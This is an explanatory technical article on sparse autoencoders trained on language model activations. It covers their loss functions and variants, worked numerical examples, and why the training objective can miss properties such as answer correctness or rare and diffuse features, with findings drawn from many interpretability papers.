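# What unsupervised sparse autoencoders represent in language model activations and what their objective leaves out

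## What is a sparse autoencoder and what is it trained to do?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It converts a vector of those numbers into a long list of units, only a few of which are non-zero, and rebuilds the vector from those few. Researchers don't specify what the units should mean, but they hope that, with so few active at a time, each will match something a person can recognise, such as French text or a mention of a particular city. Sparse autoencoders have been one of the main tools of interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, since 2023.

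### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Each step adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at each position is a running sum across the layers, called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

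An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,600 residual-stream activations. Those roughly 15 million numbers contain whatever information the model has computed about the prompt, but people can't identify that information just by looking at them.

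### Why not just read the neurons?

An MLP's inner units are called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, and the layer adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Early work suggested that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they stand for more than one thing. This would make it hard to interpret the layer by going through its neurons one by one. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

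The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out this hypothesis. A *feature* is a property that the model represents. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the reading along an absent feature's direction is slightly off zero. If each feature is absent from most inputs, two features are seldom active at once, and the network can filter out the small spurious readings.

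Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features became sparse, it began to store extra ones along overlapping directions. This shows that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the messy neurons of large models. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

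In 2026, several groups re-examined neurons and found them easier to interpret than researchers had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay presented as a working hypothesis, estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported that zeroing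 the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in another model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies to this by counting how many neurons each token needs in 23 open models, with the rise in loss held at the same 2.9%. The count increases with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. These are far too many neurons to read, even if each one is readable on its own.

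It is therefore no longer safe to justify sparse autoencoders by assuming that neurons are hopeless to interpret. A weaker premise still holds, which is that the residual stream has no neurons of its own. Elhage and colleagues show this with word embeddings. If you apply a random invertible transformation to the embedding space and undo it in the weights that follow, every coordinate changes but the model's outputs stay the same. The coordinates therefore don't identify the meaningful directions, and anyone who wants to analyze such a space has to find them another way.

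### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Bricken and colleagues found directions by training sparse autoencoders on the MLP activations of a one-layer model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to the residual stream, and went as far as GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million units. They write the basic design, which they took over from Bricken and colleagues, in three lines. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$:

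$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases to make this loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $x$ is one activation, a vector of $d$ numbers.
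- $z$ is the code, a vector of $n$ numbers, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. Each of its units is a *latent*.
- $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with one row of $d$ weights per latent. Multiplying a row by the activation measures how strongly the activation matches that latent's pattern.
- $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one number per latent, which sets how strong the match must be before the latent is active.
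- $\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces every negative number with zero.
- $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a matrix with one column per latent. That column is the latent's *decoder direction*, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active.
- $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a vector of $d$ numbers that comes off before encoding and goes back on after decoding, so the latents only have to account for departures from a fixed baseline.
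- $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ is the squared reconstruction error: subtract, square each entry, add up.
- $\|z\|_1$, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts.

Researchers commonly fix each decoder direction at length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction.

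When there are more latents than dimensions, infinitely many codes can reconstruct the same activation, and the sparsity penalty selects among them. Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder over stronger algorithms for this kind of problem, partly because it scales to billions of examples and partly because they worried that a very powerful method might find features the language model itself can't access. The autoencoder's encoder, a single matrix followed by a ReLU, is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

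For example, suppose a two-dimensional activation $x = (3, 4)$ is encoded with three latents whose decoder directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder's rows are the same three vectors, $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero, and $b_{\text{enc}} = (-4, -5, -1)$.

1. The encoder multiplies each row by the activation and gets $3$, $4$ and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$.
2. It adds the biases and gets $-1$, $-1$ and $4$.
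3. ReLU removes the negatives, so $z = (0, 0, 4)$. One latent is active.
4. The decoder computes $4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2)$.
5. The reconstruction error is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and its squared length is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$.
6. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is $0.4$, and the loss is $1.4$.

Training can lower the loss by raising the third bias to zero. The third latent then takes the value 5, the reconstruction is exact and the loss drops to $0.5$. The first two latents could also rebuild the activation exactly, with values 3 and 4, but then the penalty is $0.1 \times 7 = 0.7$. The penalty is meant to make the loss lower for one well-aligned latent than for two. However, the loss is lowest, at $0.4975$, when the third latent is $4.95$, because shrinking it slightly from 5 reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues count this shrinking of every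 active latent as a defect of the L1 penalty, and it is one reason why newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways.

The original design, *ReLU with an L1 penalty*, sets negative values to zero and adds a penalty to the loss based on the total size of the remaining values. *TopK* has no such penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. In the example, with no biases and $k = 1$, it leaves the 5 unchanged. *BatchTopK*, a variant from 2024, keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, with an average of $k$ per token. For 4,096 tokens and $k = 64$, it keeps the 262,144 largest values, so some tokens get more latents than others. *JumpReLU* gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. In the example, a threshold of 4.5 would also leave the 5 unchanged. The penalty usually used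 with JumpReLU depends on the number of active latents instead of their size.

### L0 and explained variance

Two numbers usually accompany a trained autoencoder. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one token; in the example it is 1. *Explained variance* is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

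Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. An autoencoder that always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A larger L0 generally gives a better reconstruction, so it is hard to judge either number without the other.

Even together, these measures can mislead. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B, where a few enormous activation values put about 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the combined variance in all the other directions. Explained variance also depends only on the size of the errors and, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, does not account for how much they disturb the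 model's later behaviour.

### What goes into training, and what doesn't

*Qwen-Scope*, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in May 2026, is fairly representative of current practice. It contains 14 groups of autoencoders for seven Qwen models and covers the residual stream at every layer. The autoencoders use TopK with a $k$ of 50 or 100. For Qwen3-8B, each has about 64,000 latents, so at $k = 50$ fewer than one in a thousand is active on any token. The team collected the activations by running the models on its own pretraining data, which is general text.

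Other recent releases use the same method with different text. For their release, He and colleagues ran Qwen3 models on educational web pages. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used text like Gemma 3's pretraining data. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, they continued training the autoencoders on conversations, with user prompts from public datasets and replies from Gemma.

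*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) formally defines the training set as a collection of residual-stream vectors, one per token. The autoencoder processes each vector alone, though the vector already carries some context because the language model's attention steps have mixed in information from earlier tokens. The loss has no term for the answer to the question in the text, for a grade, or for the name of any concept. The text may contain right and wrong answers, and even a teacher's comments on them, and these shape the activations. But training never compares a latent with any such judgement, and the autoencoder can leave out a property that contributes little to the squared error without raising the loss much. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their autoencoders with an extra term for how much the reconstruction changes the model's next-token predictions, but that term doesn't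 grade answers either.

After training, a researcher or another language model looks at the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a description, such as "the French latent". McDougall and colleagues use the word "latent" to distinguish what the autoencoder learned from the features that the language model supposedly has. This distinction matters most when the description is as loaded as "correct reasoning".

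### Three different claims about a property

Checking whether latents carry information about right answers requires correctness labels and probes, which sparse autoencoder training does not use. A *correctness label* is an outside judgement that an answer, program or reasoning step is right or wrong. A *probe* is a classifier trained with labels to predict a property from activations or latents. People use these tools to make three claims that are easy to confuse.

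- The activations contain the property: a probe on $x$ can predict it.
- The latents together predict the property: a probe on the whole code $z$ can do so.
- One latent stands for the property: that latent is active when the property is present and inactive when it is absent, across many kinds of text.

If one latent stands for a property, then the latents together predict it, and the activations must contain it, since the encoder computes the code from the activations alone. The converses can fail. The latents together can predict a property that no single latent stands for, and the activations can contain a property that the latents don't predict. As an example of the second case, suppose that in the earlier three-latent autoencoder with TopK, $k = 1$ and no biases, right answers produce the activation $(3.4, 3.7)$ and wrong answers $(2.6, 4.3)$. The first number alone separates them.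 But the third latent is exactly 5 in both cases and is the largest, so the code is always $(0, 0, 5)$ and no probe on the latents can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Latents can also jointly predict a property that none of them represents individually. For example, legal English might activate one latent for Latin phrases, another for numbered clauses and a third for the word "hereinafter". A probe that sums their activations would identify contracts reliably, even though each latent also activates on plenty of non-legal text.

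Single latents sometimes match properties that people chose in advance. For each of 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted a separate probe to every latent and kept the best latent. The results for GPT-4 autoencoders improved during training, even though the training didn't use the labels. But a latent can predict a property without representing it. For example, a latent for the word "therefore" would predict right answers on any test where the careful solutions happened to use that word.

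## What does the training objective reward, and what can it ignore?

A sparse autoencoder's training loss depends only on the activations, so labelling them differently doesn't change what it learns. Suppose a researcher records activations while a language model answers maths questions, and marks each answer right or wrong in a separate file. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations, swap every mark in the file, and train again from the same starting weights with the activations in the same order. The two autoencoders will be identical, but a probe trained to predict the swapped marks would give the opposite predictions to one trained on the original marks.

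The training objective doesn't reward a latent for matching correctness. If a latent does match it, the match is a by-product of reconstructing activations sparsely.

Autoencoders could still capture correctness. The same argument applies to every property a person could write down, including some that autoencoders do learn. Swapping the labels in a file that sorts texts into French and English would also change nothing, yet autoencoders learn latents for French. French text changes the activations a great deal, so a latent for it lowers the error. The single-latent probes of Gao and colleagues improved during training for the same kind of reason. Correctness could get a latent this way too, if it changes the activations enough and in a form that a few latents can express. The rest of this section is about how large that change must be and what form it must take.

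An activation contains only what the language model has computed, so no training method can extract more than that. If the model computes nothing that distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones, neither an autoencoder nor a probe can find the difference.

### Leaving out a direction costs its variance

Take any direction in activation space, given by a vector $u$ of length one. By Pythagoras, the squared reconstruction error splits into the error along $u$ and the error in all the directions perpendicular to it:

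$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 = (u \cdot x - u \cdot \hat{x})^2 + \text{squared error perpendicular to } u$$

Suppose the autoencoder leaves $u$ out, meaning that for every token its reconstruction has the same value along $u$, the mean of the activations. The contribution of $u$ to the first term, averaged over tokens, is then the average squared distance of the activations from their mean along $u$, which is their variance along $u$. The penalty for leaving out a direction is therefore the variance along it, regardless of what information the direction carries.

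Here is an example with invented numbers. A model gets 70% of its answers right. Along one direction, the average activation for right answers is 1 higher than for wrong answers, and within each group the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. No other direction differs between the groups. The variance along this direction has two parts, one from the spread within the groups and one from the gap between them:

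$$0.3^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 1^2 = 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30$$

Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100 and the autoencoder leaves 15 of it unexplained. If the autoencoder misses the correctness direction entirely, that direction accounts for 0.30 of the 15, or 2% of the error. Reconstructing it perfectly, with everything else unchanged, would raise the explained variance from 85% to 85.3%.

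A probe on the original activations would separate the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.99. AUROC, the usual measure, is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The difference in score between a random right answer and a random wrong one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$, so it is positive about 99% of the time. On the reconstruction, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.5.

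The mismatch gets worse as the direction gets smaller. If the gap is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.03, the AUROC is still 0.99, because it depends only on the ratio of the two. But the variance falls by a factor of a hundred, to 0.003, and the direction accounts for one part in 5,000 of the error.

The example shows what the loss permits, but training may not produce that result. An autoencoder that leaves 15% of the variance unexplained might lose a little in every direction and keep most of this one. In a real model, right answers probably also differ from wrong ones in many large and obvious ways, such as the difficulty of the question or the amount of hedging, and the latents would capture some of these.

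Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, makes the same point more formally. The paper considers every linear probe that someone might fit, using ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights). To get exact results, it first replaces the sparse code with a simpler restriction, which is that the reconstruction may use only a fixed number of directions. Write $s$ for the sum of squares of the activations along one of their principal directions, and $\rho$ for the strength of the ridge penalty. The cost of leaving that direction out is

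$$\text{squared error: } s \qquad\qquad \text{probe predictions: } \left(\frac{s}{s+\rho}\right)^2$$

The second loss is an average over all possible targets, and it levels off at 1. With $\rho = 1$, leaving out a direction with $s = 100$ increases squared error ten times as much as leaving out one with $s = 10$. For the probes, the two losses are 0.98 and 0.83. Squared error therefore greatly exaggerates the difference between the two directions for probes, but it still ranks them in the same order. Under this simplified restriction, an objective that weighted all targets equally would keep the same directions as squared error does, and only one that weighted some targets more than others could choose differently.

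Deshpande proves that two sparse reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 but preserve different probes. The proof uses two examples and two coordinates. The first reconstruction gets the first coordinate wrong and the second exactly right, and the second reconstruction does the reverse. Each has a squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per example. Someone who wants to predict a property from the first coordinate should prefer the second reconstruction, but squared error and L0 don't distinguish the two.

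This freedom also exists in a real model. Deshpande trained three pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One autoencoder in each pair used the usual loss, and the other added a term for the difference between what probes predict from the original activations and what they predict from the reconstructions. The extra term reduced that difference by 10.6% to 11.4%, and the reconstruction error fell very slightly. Ordinary training had thus lost some readable information that it could have kept without increasing the reconstruction error. With the extra term, about 68% of the probes' targets did noticeably better and about 9% did noticeably worse. These targets were random patterns over tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether predictions of correctness would improve or get worse.

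### The penalty removes weak features and shortchanges rare ones

The argument so far has used only the first term of the loss. The L1 penalty adds a second way to lose a property, and the mathematics is simple when the decoder directions are orthonormal, meaning that they are at right angles to each other and have length one. In that case, the loss splits into a separate problem for each latent. If the activation has a coefficient $m > 0$ along a latent's direction, the best value $z$ for that latent is the one that minimises

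$$(m - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad z \ge 0$$

The slope of this expression is $-2(m - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = m - \lambda/2$. If $m$ is less than $\lambda/2$, that value would be negative, and the best allowed choice is zero. So

$$z = \max(m - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

The penalty lowers every coefficient by the same amount and sets to zero any smaller than that amount. This reduction is why the best value in the previous section's three-latent example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, was 4.95 instead of 5. Wright and Sharkey derived the effect for sparse autoencoders in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024), noting that a strong feature's activation is too low by a constant amount and a feature below the threshold gets no activation.

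The same calculation shows how much a latent is worth. Without the latent, the coefficient adds $m^2$ to the loss. With it, the coefficient adds $\lambda m - \lambda^2/4$. The difference is $(m - \lambda/2)^2$, and the latent makes this saving only on tokens where the feature is present. If the feature is present on a share $p$ of tokens, the average saving is

$$p\,(m - \lambda/2)^2$$

Take $\lambda = 0.5$ and three features.

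- A feature with strength 1 on one token in ten saves about 0.056 per token.
- A feature with strength 1 on one token in ten thousand saves a thousandth of that.
- A feature with strength 0.3 on one token in ten saves 0.00025, which is 225 times less than the first, although it is only about three times weaker.

An autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, so training lowers the loss most by using them for common, strong features. A larger autoencoder can also represent rarer and weaker features. But adding latents doesn't guarantee better ones. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with infinitely many latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each one, but would have no structure worth studying. Even at ordinary sizes, in synthetic tests where researchers know the true features, an autoencoder with the wrong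 features can reach a lower error than one with the right ones.

Some latents also die, meaning that they stop activating and get no further training signal from the main loss. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. They added a second loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss, and they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. In their largest autoencoder, 7% of the latents were dead.

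TopK has no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't shrink activations. It keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token, so the threshold for being kept varies from token to token. A weak feature can be kept on a token with few stronger features and dropped on a token with many. Rare features are still at the same disadvantage, because a latent for one lowers the error on very few tokens.

Dropping the penalty also makes the learned latents less consistent between training runs. Delisle and Tan studied models in which one direction has most of the variance, including GPT-2, where its share is 97%. TopK can reconstruct such a direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Both give zero error, so the loss doesn't favor either. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points ended up with different sets of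 latents for the same direction. Of the 50 latents whose removal most worsened GPT-2's predictions, only 6.4% had a match in another training run. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised this to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Although the penalty distorts sizes, it helps here because badly aligned latents need larger values to reconstruct the same direction, so they are penalized more.

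### Features that spread over many directions

A property can have plenty of variance in total and still fall below the threshold everywhere, if it consists of many small parts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theorem about reasoning. It models the activation on a piece of reasoning text as a sum of two parts:

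$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is a cue, something that recurs in the same form whenever the model reasons, such as the word "wait". It always lies along the direction $v_1$ and has size $a$. The second part is $bg$, where $g$ stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the way the problem breaks into steps. The random vector $g$ follows a bell-curve distribution with equal spread in $D$ further directions, and its expected squared length is 1. The squared length of a part is its *energy*, so the second part has an expected energy of $b^2$.

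The dictionary is ideal. It has one decoder direction for the cue and one for each of the other $D$ directions, all orthonormal, so it could reconstruct $h$ exactly if there were no penalty. With an L1 penalty, Theorem 3.1 puts an upper bound on how much of the second part survives:

$$\text{expected energy recovered} \;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{D}}{2b}$$

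The quantity $u$ compares the threshold, $\lambda/2$, with the typical size of one coefficient, $b/\sqrt{D}$. As $D$ grows, the same energy is spread over more, smaller coefficients, while the threshold stays fixed. The table below uses $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so the threshold is 0.25. The last column gives the exact expected value in the same model, which is well under the bound.

| Directions ($D$) | Typical coefficient | Upper bound on energy recovered | Exact energy recovered |
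|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 144 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

A cue of size 1 starts with the same energy as the whole second part. Its single coefficient drops from 1 to 0.75, so it keeps an energy of $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$ for any $D$. At 144 directions, the code contains the cue and practically nothing else. A latent for the word "wait" would then distinguish reasoning text from other text very well, and a researcher might think it represents reasoning. Because of this risk, Ma and colleagues tried to trigger such latents with text that contains no reasoning.

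The theorem is correct, but its result depends heavily on its assumptions. Ma and colleagues call its value motivational and say that it analyses an idealised code instead of the full training process. Four of the idealisations matter most.

The first assumption is that the second part follows a bell curve that treats all directions equally, and so has no recurring patterns. If real reasoning does have recurring patterns, such as a common way of checking a sum, an autoencoder with tens of thousands of latents could give each one its own direction, and each would then behave like a cue. The theorem contrasts stable things with variable things, and it is an assumption that the stable things are words and the variable things are reasoning. If "this step follows from the last" had a steady direction of its own, the penalty would treat it exactly as it treats "wait".

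The theorem also assumes a dictionary given in advance, with as many latents as directions, whereas a real autoencoder has to learn an overlapping dictionary from data. The codes in the theorem are the best possible and may be negative. A real encoder computes its codes in one step, and its latents are usually zero or positive.

The result also depends on the ratio of $\lambda$ to $b$. If $b$ is 5 instead of 1, with $\lambda$ still 0.5 and $D$ still 144, the bound is larger than the total energy, so it rules nothing out. The exact calculation gives a recovery of about 35%.

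Many current autoencoders use TopK, for which Ma and colleagues prove a separate result. The cue keeps its full size as long as it is among the $k$ largest coefficients. The expected share of the second part's energy that survives is at most

$$\frac{k\,\big(2\ln(2D) + 2\big)}{D}$$

With $k = 1$ and $D = 144$, the bound is 9%. With $k = 50$, which *Qwen-Scope* uses, the bound rules out complete recovery only once $D$ reaches about 850. At $D = 144$, fifty latents would carry about 80% of the energy if they had nothing else to describe. Even if the second part filled the rest of Qwen3-8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the bound would be 24%. The effect is therefore much milder for TopK at realistic settings than the L1 figures suggest. How much milder depends on how many of the fifty latents are taken up by other properties of the text, such as its topic, its grammar and the current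 word, and the theorem has no term for these.

### Size and effect on the output

Squared error measures the length of the reconstruction error, not its effect on the model's predictions. The model's later layers multiply the activation by weights that amplify some directions and almost cancel others, so an error of a given length can change the predictions greatly or hardly at all.

The direction with most of the variance is an extreme case. Delisle and Tan show that, when an autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1 - w)$ times the reported figure, where $w$ is the direction's share of the variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B the factor is roughly 890. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error in the rest of that model's activations fell by 33.9% with the same number of active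 latents. Reducing that error would have lowered the ordinary loss only slightly.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) examines the direction of greatest variance in GPT-2 small's activations before layer 10. The first token of each text has an enormous value along this direction. Values at later positions also vary, but this variation hardly affects the model's output. Replacing these later values with values from other texts changed the model's predictions less than doing the same for any of the other 29 largest directions. An ordinary autoencoder still reproduced the direction faithfully, because failing to capture its variance would increase the loss. That autoencoder also had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from this direction, while an autoencoder trained partly on the model's output had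 two such latents.

The second kind of training, called *end-to-end*, puts the reconstruction into the language model and runs the remaining layers. It then compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones, rather than comparing the reconstruction with the activation. It measures the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Training updates only the autoencoder's weights. Braun and colleagues compared three kinds of autoencoder on GPT-2 small, all trained with an L1 penalty, and picked one of each kind that did similar damage to the model's predictions.

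| What training compares | Latents active per token (L0) | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation and its reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output probabilities | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output probabilities and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary autoencoder needed more than twice as many active latents as the second kind to get the same result. Braun and colleagues conclude that the ordinary autoencoder devotes part of its capacity to structure in the data that the model makes little use of. For example, it had separate latents for "by" in phrases like "led by" and "stop by", while the third kind had latents for "by" in general.

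Matching only the output is a problem because there can be many ways to produce the same probabilities. The second kind of autoencoder learned quite different latents when trained from a different random start, and the activations in later layers were far from the original ones. It seems to reach the same output through different computations, which is not much use to someone who wants to know how the model works. The third kind adds a squared-error term for the later layers and largely fixes both problems. End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long.

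*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives a reason to think that ordinary training finds mostly the right directions. Karvonen trained autoencoders in the ordinary way and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model with the reconstruction in it. In most comparisons it did as well as end-to-end training from the start. Even a rank-2 adapter, a very small correction applied directly to the autoencoder, achieved more than half of that benefit. Such small corrections shouldn't have been enough if the directions were largely wrong. Karvonen thinks ordinary autoencoders learn meaningful features and make one common, easily corrected error. However, better predictions didn't consistently mean better latents. For ReLU autoencoders,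 the short extra training improved the scores of probes on single latents but made the latents less useful for removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

End-to-end training doesn't bring correctness into the objective either. It compares the model's predictions from the autoencoder's reconstruction with its original predictions, whether those were right or wrong, so swapping all the "correct" and "incorrect" labels would again change nothing. It does change the penalty for leaving out a direction, such as one that separates sound reasoning steps from faulty ones. If later layers use that direction to correct a faulty step, leaving it out changes the next-token probabilities, and end-to-end training penalises the omission even when the direction accounts for little variance. If later layers don't use it, training on the output probabilities alone applies no penalty, whereas ordinary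 training still penalises the lost variance. The end-to-end penalty is also averaged over the training text, and in general web text very few tokens depend on whether an earlier reasoning step was sound.

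## Which features of the model do the latents recover?

Trained autoencoders have latents for many properties that people recognise. Bricken and colleagues found latents for Arabic and Hebrew script, for DNA sequences and for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. One of their larger autoencoders had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) lists a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and another for words like "the" in licences, disclaimers and court documents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports latents for comments in source code, for trade tariffs and for the jazz saxophonist John Coltrane.

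Most descriptions of latents come from reading the texts on which they are active, which is fairly weak evidence. Bricken and colleagues examined a few latents much more closely.

### Two well-documented latents

One latent, from an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, responds mainly to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. Bricken and colleagues also scored each token by how much more likely it was to appear in Arabic script than in text generally. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with this score.

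The latent also affected the model's output as expected. Subtracting its contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script. They then trained a second language model from a different random start, with its own autoencoder, and found a latent in that autoencoder whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the original latent's.

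However, the latent was inactive on several examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different latent was active on exactly those examples.

The second example is a DNA latent, which activates on long strings of the capital letters A, C, G and T. Its activity correlated at 0.8 with a simple test for such strings. All ten randomly chosen examples with strong activation were DNA. Text with weak activation often failed the test, but this was partly because the test missed DNA written with spaces or punctuation.

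To test whether these latents reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model learned, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Training the language model had therefore added structure that the autoencoder could find.

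Bricken and colleagues say they picked these examples because they were easy to analyse. Both properties are visible in the characters and strongly affect which token comes next. An answer's correctness is usually not visible in its characters.

### Recovery when the true features are known

Well-documented examples can't show what share of a model's features have a latent, because nobody has a complete list of the features. Researchers therefore also test autoencoders on synthetic activations, which they build from features they chose.

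Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each synthetic activation is a sum of the features that happen to be present:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength, which varies around 1. On average, 20 features are present at once. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity matched the data exactly. To measure recovery, the researchers compared each true direction with the nearest decoder direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

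The tests covered TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders. A Matryoshka autoencoder must reconstruct the activation using only its first group of latents, then using a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full set.

With equal frequencies, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a decoder direction with a similarity above 0.8. With unequal frequencies, which are more realistic, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

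The loss explains this bias towards frequent features. In this experiment, feature frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. The rarest half account for less than 1%, so an autoencoder can leave them out with almost no increase in loss.

Three designs failed even when all features were equally common, so frequency doesn't explain those failures. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions during training. But this advantage didn't carry over to a real model, where even TopK autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values remained competitive with fully trained ones.

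The experiment's 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions also may not represent a language model well. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives a formula for how close random directions come to their nearest neighbours. By this formula, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.36 in this experiment, but would be about 0.08 for a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

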